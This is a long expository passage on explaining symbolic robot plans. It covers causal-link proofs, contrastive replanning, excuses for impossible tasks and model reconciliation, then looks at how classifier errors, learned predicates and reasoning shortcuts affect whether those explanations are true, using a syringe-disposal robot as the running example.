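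In *Making Hybrid Plans More Clear to Human Users*, Seegebarth, Müller and colleagues (2012) describe a program that constructs each explanation as a logical proof about the plan. They call these explanations "provably correct" with respect to the planner.

When a symbolic planner has done the planning, the plan follows from the goal, the starting state and the action models, and the explanation uses only those. The argument for faithfulness is that the explanation therefore reports what produced the plan. That conclusion needs more care, because a program can show why a finished plan works without looking at how the planner found it.

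### Subgoals and causal links

If someone asks the syringe robot why it opened the bin, the shortest answer is the subgoal the action serves, which is to get the syringe into the bin. An action serves a subgoal if it makes the subgoal true or prepares for a later action that does.

A program can find the subgoal by following the plan's causal links. In a causal link, one action makes a predicate true, a later action has that predicate as a precondition, and no action between them makes it false. Seegebarth and colleagues treat the starting state as the first step of the plan and the goal as the last, so the four-action plan has these links:

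| Predicate | Made true by | Needed by |
|---|---|---|
| closed(bin) | starting state | *open* |
| handempty | starting state | *open*, *pick* |
| on(syringe, tray) | starting state | *pick* |
| open(bin) | *open* | *place-in*, *close* |
| holding(syringe) | *pick* | *place-in* |
| handempty | *place-in* | *close* |
| in(syringe, bin) | *place-in* | goal |
| closed(bin) | *close* | goal |

Opening the bin makes open(bin) true, which *place-in* requires, and *place-in* achieves part of the goal. Seegebarth and colleagues turn such a chain into a proof with two rules. A step is necessary if it makes part of the goal true, or if it makes true a precondition of another necessary step. In planners that break large tasks into smaller ones, a step can also be necessary because it belongs to a larger task. In one example, a plan for sending a photo from a phone begins with opening the album, and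 the proof links that step to the task of sending the picture. Ulm University's *PANDA Explanation*, a tool based on this work, translates the proofs into English or German.

*Axiom Learning and Belief Tracing for Transparent Decision Making in Robotics* (Mota and Sridharan, 2020) uses a similar method on a Baxter robot that arranges objects on a table. When someone asks why the robot picked up a blue block first, the program looks for a later action that was impossible until the robot moved the blue block. The robot answers that it had to pick up the orange block, which was below the blue one.

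The table of links doesn't explain why the robot opened the bin *before* picking up the syringe. Neither action prepares for the other, so no link connects them. Opening the bin requires an empty hand, and picking up the syringe would fill it, so the robot has to open the bin first. Planning researchers call this kind of conflict a threat. Seegebarth and colleagues record threats separately because some orderings in a plan have no other justification.

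Causal links can also justify a step the robot should have skipped. In the six-action plan produced by badly ordered subgoals, the robot picked up the syringe too early, yet the causal links still prove that first pick necessary. It made holding(syringe) true, which *put-down* requires. *Put-down* emptied the hand, which *open* requires, and *open* led to the goal. Seegebarth and colleagues note that "necessary" means only that the plan fails without the step, and that a different plan might not need it. Here, the plan would be better without both the first pick and the *put-down*, but removing only the pick breaks it.

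Another problem for the faithfulness argument is that causal links show why a plan works, but not always why the planner chose its steps. Some planners build a plan link by link, adding each action to supply a precondition, so the links record why each action was added. Fast Downward, the planner in several of the systems above, searches forward from the starting state and keeps no such record. Seegebarth and colleagues note that a program can compute the links afterwards from the finished plan. But if GPT-5 or a nurse had written the same plan, the program would produce the same explanation, word for word. The explanation would be correct in every case, but only a planner that builds its plans from links is sure to have added the steps for those reasons. Fox and colleagues likewise distinguish making sense of a plan from explaining a planner's decisions.

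### Why the robot opened the bin first

A nurse who asks "Why did you open the bin first?" probably means "Why didn't you pick up the syringe first?" Fox and colleagues propose a way to answer such contrastive questions:

1. Follow the robot's plan up to the point where the person would have done something else.
2. Insert the person's action.
3. Run the planner again from the resulting state.
4. Compare the two plans.

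In the syringe example, the person's action comes first. After picking up the syringe, the robot can only put it down again. That restores the starting state, from which the shortest plan takes four actions. The total is 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 actions.

| Action | Robot's plan | Plan with the nurse's first action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *open* the bin | *pick* up the syringe |
| 2 | *pick* up the syringe | *put-down* the syringe on the tray |
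| 3 | *place-in* the bin | *open* the bin |
| 4 | *close* the bin | *pick* up the syringe again |
| 5 | | *place-in* the bin |
| 6 | | *close* the bin |

The robot can therefore answer: "I need an empty hand to open the bin. If I had picked up the syringe first, I would have had to put it down and pick it up again, for a total of six actions instead of four."

Fox and colleagues noticed that a planner may undo the person's action, as it does here, and they suggest forbidding it from returning to the state in which the person stepped in. With that rule, the syringe robot has no plan. This makes the answer even simpler, because once the robot has picked up the syringe, it can only put it back, which the rule forbids.

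In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) turn the person's question into a constraint, add it to the PDDL files and rerun the planner. For the nurse's question, the constraint is that a *pick* must come before *open*, and the shortest plan again has six actions. To find out what people ask, they showed 15 participants plans for three tasks and collected 168 questions, 151 of which they could turn into constraints. The most common type, with 75 questions, was why an action was in the plan at all, and ten questions were about order. In *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, a review of how robots explain their behaviour, Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026) use a three-step "ladder" of causal reasoning. They place this kind of replanning on the top step, which is imagining what would have happened otherwise,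 and an approach based on causal links one step lower.

Learning that the alternative plan is longer may not satisfy the person who asked. In an example from Fox and colleagues, a user asks why one planetary rover took a rock sample when a second could have done it. Giving the job to the second rover lengthens the mission from 53 to 63 time units. This shows that the first plan is better, but it doesn't explain why the second rover ends up doing everything. According to the task description, the first rover can't reach the soil sample and doesn't carry the right camera, so the rock sample is the only job it can do. The answer about the syringe is more satisfying because it includes the precondition as well as the count.

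The answer is faithful if the planner guarantees a shortest plan, because the two extra actions then rule out the other order, however the search went. An engineer can test this by changing the files. If the robot gets a second hand, it can open the bin while holding the syringe, and both orders take four actions. The planner might still open the bin first, perhaps only because that action comes first in the file, and the faithful answer would then be that either order would have worked. If the planner returns the first valid plan it finds, rather than guaranteeing a shortest one, the comparison shows that its plan is shorter but not that it chose the plan for that reason. Krarup and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations can't directly answer questions about the planning process.

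The comparison must also come from the planner and files that produced the original plan. *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019) makes this a design principle, arguing that users in safety-critical work would not accept an explanation from a planner or model other than their own. If a language model wrote the plan, a symbolic planner could still compare the two orders, but the nurse would learn what the symbolic planner would have done, not why the language model wrote the plan it did.

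### When there is no plan

Now suppose the sharps bin is locked, *open* requires unlocked(bin), and the robot has no action for unlocking the bin. The robot can only pick up the syringe and put it down again, so it can reach only two states. The syringe isn't in the bin in either state, so the task is impossible.

A proof for a larger task can be far too long to read. In *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020) describe certificates that cover every state a robot can reach, which they consider useful to engineers but too complicated for end users. A planner's failure to find a plan also doesn't prove that none exists, and Fox and colleagues warn that planners are typically not very good at proving this.

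*Coming Up with Good Excuses* (Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues, 2010) takes a more practical approach, defining an excuse as a change to the starting state that would make a plan possible. The change must not alter anything that could itself contribute to the goal, since otherwise the robot could offer the useless excuse that the syringe isn't already in the bin. In the paper's example, a household robot can't tidy the kitchen table because the kitchen door is locked. The syringe robot could similarly say that it could dispose of the syringe if the bin were unlocked.

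Göbelbecker and colleagues call an excuse acceptable if it contains no unnecessary changes, and good if no other excuse explains it further. For example, if the robot could unlock the bin with a key but the key is out of reach, the unreachable key is a better excuse than the lock. An excuse can also add an object. The idea grew out of work on a real household robot whose camera sometimes failed to detect things. A robot that has overlooked the sharps bin could say that it would be able to finish if there were one, and a nurse standing beside the bin would know that the robot had missed it.

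In *Why Couldn't You do that?*, Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues (2019) instead look for the first subgoal that the robot can't reach. Their subgoals are landmarks, conditions that every valid plan must make true at some point. An impossible task has no valid plans to extract landmarks from, so the program first removes predicates until the task becomes possible. If it leaves out the lock, every plan has to achieve holding(syringe), open(bin) and in(syringe, bin), and then close the bin. The program then tests these landmarks on the full task. The robot can pick up the syringe but can't open the bin, so it can tell the nurse that the bin is locked and that it can't dispose of the syringe without opening it. *Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* (2025) applies a similar idea to tasks that combine separate actions with continuous change.

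Plans can also fail halfway. Fox and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle on an inspection mission whose software kept a list of facts that later actions depended on. At time 215, the vehicle observed that two waypoints were not connected after all. It was due to move between them at time 401. The software could therefore justify replanning by naming the fact that had changed and the action that was no longer possible.

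### Telling people only what they don't know

A person who already knows how the robot works needs only part of these explanations. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, start from two symbolic world models: the robot's own, and the one that the person has in mind. A plan puzzles the person when it is the cheapest plan in the first model but not in the second. The explanation is a set of corrections to the person's model. It is complete when

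C(π*, M̂) = C*(M̂)

where π* is the robot's plan, M̂ is the person's model after the corrections, C(π*, M̂) is the cost of the plan in that model, and C*(M̂) is the lowest cost of any plan in it. In other words, the person can no longer think of a better plan. Every correction must agree with the robot's model, and the program searches for the smallest set that works. The textbook *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) uses the same definition.

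One example is the Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its body before it moves, or it may topple over. Someone who doesn't know this would expect the robot to pick up a block and drive off. Telling them that moving requires a tucked arm is enough to explain the extra step.

Suppose the nurse is used to bins with a flap that gives way when pushed. In the nurse's model, *place-in* doesn't need open(bin), so the job takes two actions, *pick* and *place-in*, and the robot's four-action plan looks wasteful. The robot only has to tell the nurse the missing fact, that the bin must be open before the robot can put anything in. With that correction, the nurse can't find a plan shorter than four actions.

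But the nurse may still wonder why the robot opens the lid before picking up the syringe. People can open a lid with an elbow while holding something, so the nurse may not know that the robot needs an empty hand to do it. In the nurse's model, both orders then take four actions. The robot's plan is as short as any other in that model, so the explanation counts as complete even though it doesn't mention the empty hand. Later versions of the method can take account of an alternative that the person names. If the nurse asks about picking up the syringe first, the missing fact is that *open* needs an empty hand.

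Chakraborti and colleagues tested their search on three planning domains. To stand in for the person's model, they used versions of the robot's model with parts removed at random. In block stacking, two or three corrections were enough when the models differed in ten places. But on one problem, the search took 18 seconds when there were three differences and almost two hours when there were ten.

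The method also assumed that the robot knows the person's model and that the person plans as well as a computer. In their 2020 survey, Chakraborti and colleagues describe attempts to relax both assumptions, such as using several possible models of the person or simplifying the model used in the explanation. If the robot guessed wrongly about the nurse, it might repeat things the nurse already knows and omit necessary information, though the wrong guess would not make the explanation false.

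Corrections must agree with the robot's model. The 2017 paper points out that a planner could otherwise produce explanations that contradict its own model and so deceive people. This requirement does not catch errors in the model itself. If the file wrongly states that the bin needs no latch, the robot will pass that mistake on to the nurse.

### Symbols for talking and symbols for deciding

All these methods need words that the person and the robot share. Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021), in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, argue that AI systems should be able to communicate in symbols whether or not they reason in them. They think that exchanging images, videos and recorded movements instead would demand too much of people in complicated tasks. They also argue that the symbols should come from the people who will use them, because a machine's own abstractions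 may mean nothing to anyone else.

Kambhampati and colleagues argue that symbolic explanations are useful. They accept that the symbols may be only an interface to a system that decides in some other way, and that the explanations would then approximate its reasoning. In one of their projects, a program runs an opaque system many times and uses concepts supplied by the user to learn preconditions that fit the system's behaviour. It also estimates how certain each precondition is. A vision-language-action model could have such an interface, and its explanations might be very helpful, but someone would have to test whether they were faithful. The argument from design applies only when the robot's planner uses open(bin) and handempty to make its decisions.

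### What the plan leaves out

Every explanation of a plan takes the goal as given. Seegebarth and colleagues call the problem specification "unquestionable", and Krarup and colleagues assume that the user and the planner have the same goal. Those were reasonable choices when a person wrote the goal. If a language model writes in(syringe, general-waste), each step has a sound proof, but the only answer to "Why that bin?" is that the goal specified it. A contrastive answer, which compares this plan with one that uses the sharps bin, could mislead the nurse. It would show that the sharps bin takes two more actions, so the nurse might conclude that the robot chose general waste to save effort, although the planner never compared the two bins.

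Even when the language model chooses the wrong goal, a nurse can read that goal in the symbolic plan and stop the robot. But to predict whether the model will make the same mistake again, an investigator needs an explanation of the model itself.

The plan also can't explain anything its predicates don't describe. In the syringe domain, the six predicates can't explain to the nurse why the robot pushed so hard on the lid, or moved so fast with a needle in its gripper. Engineers can add more predicates. Some versions of PDDL also include numbers and durations, and *A Logic-based Explanation Generation Framework for Classical and Hybrid Planning Problems* extends model reconciliation to actions that take time and to continuous processes. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that when a program can't find an explanation in its current vocabulary, it should treat this as a sign that a concept is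 missing and ask the person to supply one.

This reply works when the new concept affects planning. If the planner must choose between a fast and a slow way of carrying the syringe, and the action model rules out the fast one near people, then speed is part of the explanation. If a separate controller chooses the speed, a speed predicate added to the log afterward only describes the movement. Each new predicate also needs a classifier, which may get the predicate's value wrong.

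A symbolic plan doesn't explain how the controller moves the arm. The plan explains why the robot picked up the syringe after opening the bin, but not why the gripper approached from the left or why the arm passed so close to the nurse's face. In some robots, a program that computes collision-free paths makes those choices, and in others a neural policy does. The study by Krarup and colleagues is limited evidence that people would rarely ask about such movements. Its participants asked mostly about the plan, but they were looking at computer-generated plans. The researchers also set aside a few questions as out of scope, including some about the animation that displayed the plan, and questions about movement are harder to set aside when a real arm is holding a needle.

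A symbolic plan helps to locate a failure. If holding(syringe) is still false after a *pick*, and the classifier is right, the fault lies in how the robot carried out the action rather than in the choice of action. An engineer can then examine the gripper or the neural policy, but will need other methods to find out why the *pick* failed.

A long plan can have too many correct explanations for anyone to read. Seegebarth and colleagues tested their program on a plan whose 26 actions came from breaking down 21 larger tasks. For each action or task, the program found between 1 and 8,147 explanations, with an average of 961, in at most two seconds. Steps near the beginning tended to have the most, because many chains of links led from them to the goal. Sakai and Nagai similarly argue that a household robot that explained all its actions would give its user far more information than the user could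 take in.

Nobody has to read all the explanations, since the nurse asks one question and needs one answer. In their survey, Chakraborti and colleagues also describe programs that find the fewest causal links needed to justify each action, leave out less important predicates, or summarise a plan by its subgoals and show the details on request. The robot could say "I'm getting the bin ready for the syringe" and mention the lid and the empty hand only if the nurse asks.

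Seegebarth and colleagues admit that leaving steps out of a proof technically makes it incorrect, although a listener with enough knowledge may be able to fill the gap. Most nurses could do that when the explanation involves only a syringe and a bin. For a robot that works all afternoon on a ward with thirty objects, an engineer would have to decide which of the many correct explanations to give and how much of it to leave out, and the action models don't determine either choice.

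## Whether the predicates are true of the scene and mean what they say

An explanation drawn from a symbolic plan depends on the symbolic state the planner started from. Suppose the syringe robot tells the nurse, "The bin was closed, and I need an empty hand to open it." If someone had already opened the bin, the explanation is false, even if it fits the action models.

The planner gets its facts from predicate classifiers. Some are single lines of code that compare the gripper's width with a threshold. Others are neural networks trained for one predicate, or prompts to a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. The planner receives only true or false from each classifier, so it uses wrong answers the same way it uses correct ones.

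It also shapes the explanation, which is why the robot that pushed a needle against a clear plastic lid gave a reason that was faithful to how it chose the action but false about the bin. A nurse who wasn't looking at the bin can't tell, because "the bin was open" reads the same whether or not it is true.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a plan depends on 20 grounded predicates, and the classifiers read each one correctly 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 readings are right is

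0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

so the robot starts from a partly false picture about one time in three. To get all 20 right 95% of the time, it would need to read each one correctly about 99.7% of the time.

Real errors are rarely independent. An arm in front of the camera can spoil several readings at once, which concentrates the errors in a few images and leaves more of the others free of them. If each predicate is 98% accurate, the chance that every predicate in a state is correct could be anywhere from 60%, if no two errors ever coincide, to 98%, if they always do.

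A single explanation mentions only a few predicates, so it is more likely to be true than the whole state. Two independent readings that are each 98% accurate are both right about 96% of the time. But reports of rare conditions can be wrong much more often. Sharps bins, for example, are nearly always shut. Suppose the robot approaches 1,000 of them, 50 of which are open, and its classifier is right 98% of the time about both open and closed bins. It reports 49 of the open bins as open, along with 19 of the 950 closed ones, so 28% of its 68 reports of an open bin are false. These false reports also make the robot skip a step and fail, which is when someone is likely to ask for an explanation.

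A program can catch some errors by checking the readings against each other. A lid can't be open and closed at once, and the syringe can't be on the tray and in the gripper. But if the classifiers report a shut bin as open and not closed, the program won't catch the error, because the two wrong readings are consistent.

### Tests of perception

Classifier accuracy depends heavily on the scene. *SYMBOLIZER* (Azirar, Ajanovic and Blum, 2026) tested three vision-language models on images with known symbolic states. Each model first lists the objects it detects, then fills in a form in which each slot of a predicate accepts only listed objects of the right type. This rules out misspelled names and invented predicates, so most of the remaining errors are perceptual.

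Their score, F1, combines precision P (the share of reported predicates that are true) with recall R (the share of true predicates that the model reports):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A perfect reading scores 1.

| Images | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real blocks, photographed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.883 |
| Simulated blocks in 3D | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.881 |
| Simulated Tower of Hanoi in 3D | 0.950 | 0.763 | 0.841 |
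| Simulated kitchen | 0.851 | 0.695 | 0.754 |

The best model looks close to solving the problem for stacked blocks. In the kitchen, it found every object but still made mistakes about their properties and relations. Azirar and colleagues attribute these mistakes to small objects that are hard to tell apart, and to predicates that never change during a task, which are hard for a model to learn from a few examples.

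F1 ignores the predicates that the model correctly left out, which are the great majority in most scenes, so an F1 of 0.851 doesn't mean that 85% of the readings were right. Planning results show better how errors build up. On a flat, cartoon-like version of the blocks task, Mistral Small scored 0.969 for predicates and 0.890 for the goals it had to translate from English, yet a planner working from its output solved only 32% of the problems.

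Retrying when the planner reports an error is of limited help. The same group reran ViLaIn, an older system that retries in this way and passes each image through an object detector, a captioning model and a language model. With Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite as the language model, two retries raised its predicate score on the real blocks from 0.264 to 0.323, but slightly lowered its score on photographs of a Tower of Hanoi, from 0.658 to 0.641. Azirar and colleagues point out that a retry doesn't involve another look at the scene, so it favours a state that the planner can use over one that is true. Repair loops for PDDL problem files have the same weakness.

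In *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) separated choosing predicates from judging whether they are true of an image. They compared their system, UniPred, which trains small neural classifiers on 20 demonstrations of a task, with Pix2Pred, which uses GPT-4o to judge the predicates from the image. Because Pix2Pred failed to propose some essential predicates, they gave it a correct set. In a further version, they also told it whether some relations held, such as whether the robot was near the box. The tasks were clearing toys off a table before wiping it, and retrieving objects from clutter. The table gives the share of new arrangements for which each system found a workable plan from photographs.

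| System | Table cleaning | Cluttered retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| UniPred | 92.0% | 98.0% |
| Pix2Pred with correct predicates | 33.3% | 18.0% |
| Pix2Pred with correct predicates and some correct readings | 73.3% | 87.3% |

GPT-4o misread the scene too often for a correct vocabulary to be enough. Correcting a few kinds of reading accounted for most of the improvement. GPT-4o is now an old model, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores suggest that a newer one would do better, but nobody has repeated this comparison with one.

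Wang and colleagues also tested two of their own classifiers, each on 100 photographs with unfamiliar objects and backgrounds. The predicate was true in half of each set. The classifier for whether a toy was in the box was right 97% of the time, and the one for whether the robot's hand was empty was right 88% of the time. They reached those figures after expanding the training set twentyfold with altered copies of the original images. When they ran UniPred on a real arm, most of the remaining failures came from misread predicates in situations unlike the demonstrations.

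Classifiers of this kind often get a hint about what to expect. Pix2Pred gives the vision-language model the image from before the action, the earlier truth values and the name of the action, and prompts it to state what changes the action should have caused before it describes what is visible. This context helps when the robot's arm hides the object, but it also makes the check on an action partly dependent on the action model. If the robot closes its gripper beside the syringe and misses, a vision-language model that has just written that the robot should now be holding a syringe may be more likely to report holding(syringe). Pix2Pred reports that the model sometimes reasoned from a wrong earlier value, and that it had to check its answers a second time during training.

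### Where predicates come from

In the syringe domain, an engineer chose the predicates, decided what they meant and supplied the classifiers. This becomes laborious when a robot handles many kinds of object, because the engineer must foresee every distinction that will matter. Several research groups have therefore built robots that learn predicates from demonstrations or from their own attempts.

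*VISUALPREDICATOR* (Liang, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) represents each predicate as a short Python program. The program for Holding returns false if the gripper's fingers are open. Otherwise, it crops the image to the gripper and the block and asks a vision-language model whether the robot is holding that block. Other programs don't use camera images. For example, a block counts as on a plate if it lies directly on the plate or on another block that is on the plate.

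The robot starts with basic skills and almost no information about when they work. It tries out plans. A vision-language model then compares situations in which a skill succeeded with those in which it failed, or scenes before and after an action, and writes candidate predicates. A search program keeps a small set that predicts which attempts will succeed. Once the robot has found enough working plans, the search favours predicates that also make planning efficient. In a coffee-making domain, the robot began with 800 failed plans and had none after eight rounds of learning, when it was using 9 of the 46 candidate predicates. Liang and colleagues report that, across five simulated domains, the robot solved nearly all the test tasks, about as many as a planner with hand-designed predicates. A vision-language model that planned directly did worse in every domain.

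*From Pixels to Predicates* (Athalye, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) presents Pix2Pred, a system that learns only from demonstrations. A vision-language model looks at photographs of a person doing a task and proposes every predicate that might be relevant, along with synonyms and antonyms. This typically produces more than a hundred candidates. A search program then adds predicates one at a time, keeping those that best help a planner reproduce the demonstrations. When the researchers kept all the candidates instead, the system solved none of the tasks.

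Athalye and colleagues tested the method on a Spot robot after 6 demonstrations of cleaning up a room and 10 of operating a juicer. It produced a correct plan in all 15 cleaning trials and in 10 of 15 juicer trials, compared with 11 and 5 for a vision-language model that planned directly from the same demonstrations. They traced all the real-world failures, and most of those in simulation, to misread predicates rather than to a bad world model. For the juicer trials, they also marked out and labelled two areas on the table, because the vision-language model used to read the predicates failed to identify whether a cup was under the right valve, whatever name they gave the predicate.

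Both systems assume that things change only when the robot acts. In *EXOPREDICATOR* (Liang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), the robot also learns about processes that run by themselves, such as a jug filling under a tap, including how long they take. A language model proposes the predicates and the conditions for each process, and a statistical score weighs how well each candidate fits the observations against how complicated it is. The robot solved nearly all the tasks in three simulated domains and over 80% in two others. In one of the harder domains, it had to boil water without spilling any. Water spills if the tap is on with nothing under it, or if the jug under it is full, but the robot learned only the first condition. If asked whether a full jug might overflow, it would have said no, which would have been consistent with its world model but wrong.

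IVNTR, which Li, Silver and colleagues presented in 2025, does without a vision-language model and invents its predicates as neural networks. UniPred builds on it. Nobody tells either system whether a predicate is true in a given image. Training relies on a list of numbers, one for each action:

Δ = (δ₁, …, δ_M), with each δ equal to 1, 0 or −1

A 1 means the action makes the predicate true, −1 means it makes it false, and 0 means it doesn't change it. For the predicate "the hand is empty", picking something up gets −1, placing it gets 1 and pushing a box gets 0. The system trains a network so that its output changes in this pattern across the demonstrations. If no network fits the pattern, the pattern was probably wrong, and the system tries another. IVNTR searches through the possible patterns, while UniPred uses a language model to suggest them and gives it feedback on how well each one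 worked.

UniPred and IVNTR both solved every test task in a simulated domain where a robot matches tools to screws, bolts and nails, but UniPred took a little over three hours to learn and IVNTR took more than twelve. Two neural policies that imitated the same demonstrations solved none of the tasks. These are strong results for planning, but neither the training nor the test requires the predicates to correspond to anything a person would recognise.

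### Names and what stands behind them

A planner works just as well when every name in its files is a random string. Only the classifier connects open(bin) to a lid. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called the question of how symbols get their meaning the symbol grounding problem. He compared a purely symbolic system to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. A camera lets a robot connect its predicates to the scene, but what they mean depends on what the classifier responds to.

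Some learned predicates are not designed to be readable. In a simulated kitchen task that involved boiling a kettle, Pix2Pred kept a single new predicate, which tests whether a burner surface's recorded value z is above 1.59. In the learned action model, turning the knob makes the predicate true, and pushing the kettle onto the burner boils the water only if the predicate is already true. It evidently stands for "the burner is on". The predicate works well in planning, but an explanation such as "I turned the knob so that z would exceed 1.59" would not help a cook.

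UniPred's internal names are no more informative. One of its predicates is called P_toy_table_0, which shows only that it relates toys to tables. A person has to infer from its behaviour that it means something like "the toy is on the table". Borys and Stepanova (2026), in *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming*, report that IVNTR's designers say its predicates are hard to interpret. When Wang and colleagues removed the names of actions and known predicates from the prompt that guides UniPred's language model, success on new tasks hardly changed (91.9% against 92.3%), but learning took more than three times as long.

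A misleading predicate name can be worse than an obscure one because people are less likely to question it. In VisualPredicator's coffee domain, the robot can pick up the jug only if the handle faces the right way, so it sometimes has to turn the jug first. The vision-language model wrote a predicate called JugTilted, which is true whenever the jug's rotation differs from zero by more than a small amount, and the learned action for picking up the jug requires JugUpright. A jug that stands straight with its handle turned away therefore counts as tilted. The robot still plans correctly, but if someone asked why it had turned the jug, it would answer that the jug wasn't upright. The person would see an upright jug and might conclude that the camera was faulty.

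An engineer can find that mistake by reading two lines of Python. When the classifier is a question to a vision-language model, the engineer can read the question but not how the network answers it. In another of VisualPredicator's domains, some blocks were too heavy to lift, and the researchers planned to mark the difference by material. The model proposed sensible predicates, IsWood and IsMetal, but couldn't reliably tell which blocks they applied to. White and black blocks didn't work either, so the researchers settled on green and red. A robot can plan correctly in that domain with a predicate for colour. But its explanation for leaving a block alone would then be about the block's colour, and would be false if someone painted a light block the colour of the heavy ones.

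If the model in Pix2Pred proposes both "next to" and "touching", the search keeps whichever is labeled more consistently and is more useful for planning. This is sensible, since an unreliable predicate produces bad plans. But the chosen word is the one that happened to work in the demonstrations, so a user may read more into the difference between "next to" and "touching" than the selection process justifies.

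### Right answers from wrong concepts

A neuro-symbolic model takes a reasoning shortcut when it reaches correct answers through concepts with the wrong meaning. Marconato, Teso and colleagues analysed the problem in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023). In their driving example, a car has to stop for pedestrians and for red lights. A network that confuses the two still stops every time, so its correct decisions don't reveal the confusion. The same network would be dangerous in an ambulance allowed to pass red lights.

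The syringe robot could learn a similar shortcut. Suppose it learns holding(syringe) only from how the predicate should change after each action. The predicate should become true after *pick*, become false after *put-down* and *place-in*, and stay the same after *open* and *close*. If every *pick* in the demonstrations succeeds, a network that detects closed fingers fits this pattern as well as one that detects a syringe between them. The two networks differ only when the robot misses the syringe. With the first network, the robot still reports holding(syringe), moves its empty hand to the bin and opens its fingers. If in(syringe, bin) has a similar flaw, the robot will tell the nurse that it has disposed of the syringe when it is still on the tray.

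High success rates can't rule out shortcuts, because shortcuts by definition do well on the training tasks. Wang and colleagues used a better test, photographs of unfamiliar scenes. A classifier that relied on some incidental feature of the original table would probably have scored lower than 97% and 88% on those photographs. However, the researchers could run this test only because they already knew which of their learned predicates meant "hand empty".

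Action models can contain the same kind of mistake. Liang and colleagues describe a robot in the coffee domain that learns an action's preconditions by collecting everything that was true each time the action worked. With one cup, the jug is always in the machine just before the robot pours, so the robot learns that pouring requires the jug to be there. Given several cups, it puts the jug back in the machine before filling each one. If asked why, it would faithfully cite that precondition, although pouring doesn't require it. VisualPredicator avoids this particular error by preferring the simplest preconditions that separate success from failure, which leaves only the requirement that the jug contain coffee.

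Noise makes learned preconditions less strict than they look. In its simulated tasks, Pix2Pred accepted a predicate as a precondition if it was true in 80% of the examples, because requiring 100% would have let a few misreadings rule out good preconditions. The planner then treats the precondition as absolute. A robot's explanation such as "I had to clear the grill first" may therefore rest on a condition that the classifier did not find in one example out of five.

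### Simple predicates and rules

One remedy is to judge only simple predicates directly from camera images. Borys and Stepanova object to using a single query to a vision-language model to decide a predicate such as "the jug is full". They would rather define complicated predicates by rules over simpler ones, and learn the rules by inductive logic programming, in which a program searches for rules that, together with known facts, imply all the positive examples and none of the negative ones.

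Their test domain involves building towers from blocks. The program first learned which material belongs at each height, then what counts as a tower, and finally where towers may stand, and it could use the earlier rules in the later ones. One of the learned rules is

```
target_z(B,Z) :- material(B,M), stone(M), z1(Z).
```

which states that a stone block B belongs at the lowest level. The definition of a tower refers to itself (a block at the right level, followed by a tower starting one level up), so it also covers towers taller than any in the training examples. With 243 examples in total, all the learned rules matched the correct ones. When the researchers picked examples by hand, 77 were enough. With fewer examples, the robot could reach its goal more often than its rules were correct, which is the shortcut problem again, only this time in rules that a person can read and correct.

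In this synthetic experiment, the program was given the blocks' materials and positions rather than having to read them from a camera, and a person had specified which predicates to learn and which ones the rules could use. So the experiment supports the claim that rules can be compact and readable, but doesn't test whether simpler questions lead to more accurate readings. Some arithmetic suggests when they would. If a direct query is right 88% of the time, and a rule needs three simple readings that are each right 97% of the time, the rule has all its inputs right about 91% of the time, a small gain. If each reading is right only 95% of the time, that falls to 86%, and the direct query is better unless the errors tend to cancel out.

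### Keeping track of doubt

All these planners treat a predicate as either true or false. Even Pix2Pred, which lets the vision-language model answer "unknown", counts that answer as "false". An obvious improvement is to keep the uncertainty. Liang and colleagues suggest attaching a number to each reading, such as 0.9 for "the jug is full". Borys and Stepanova propose passing such numbers through the rules to calculate how certain a conclusion is.

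For the syringe, *place-in* requires holding(syringe) and open(bin). If the classifiers give these predicates probabilities of 0.97 and 0.80, and their errors are independent, the probability that both hold is about 0.78. An engineer could have the robot look again from another angle whenever that probability is below 0.95. The robot could also explain its action more accurately by saying "the bin was probably open" instead of "the bin was open", so a nurse would know to check the bin.

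None of the three groups that propose this has tested it. SYMBOLIZER's formal definitions include a probability for every predicate, but its experiments set them all to 0 or 1. The probabilities would also have to be calibrated, so that about 90% of the readings marked 0.9 are right. Shortcuts make this harder, since a network that has learned to detect closed fingers can report full confidence that the robot is holding a syringe. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024), by Marconato and colleagues, addresses this overconfidence by training several networks that agree on the final answers but differ in their concepts. Where the networks disagree about a concept, the combined system reports low confidence in it, even though its final answers are right.

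### Asking people to check

A nurse can tell at a glance whether a bin is open, and Wang and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of how much such help could improve a robot's performance. They supplied Pix2Pred with correct readings of the kind a person standing beside the robot could provide. Those readings more than doubled its success on new tasks in table cleaning and raised it almost fivefold in retrieval. Real people would be slower than a data file and would make some mistakes, so these gains are closer to an upper limit than to a prediction of what human help would achieve.

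A program can keep the number of questions small by following the plan's causal links back to the starting state and listing the facts the plan relies on. The four-action syringe plan relies on three: the bin is closed, the robot's hand is empty, and the syringe is on the tray. A screen could show the nurse only those three. If the classifier had wrongly reported that the bin was open, the resulting shorter plan would rely on that reading, and the nurse would see "the bin is open" on the list.

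Checking a predicate's meaning takes more than this. A nurse who confirms holding(syringe) a hundred times, always with a syringe in the gripper, still can't tell whether the classifier responds to the syringe or to the closed fingers. That requires cases that separate the two, such as a closed gripper that is empty or holding a pen. Somebody has to think of those cases and photograph them before the robot reaches the ward, and for a predicate called P_toy_table_0 they would first have to guess what it is supposed to mean.

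## Computed explanations compared with explanations written by a language model

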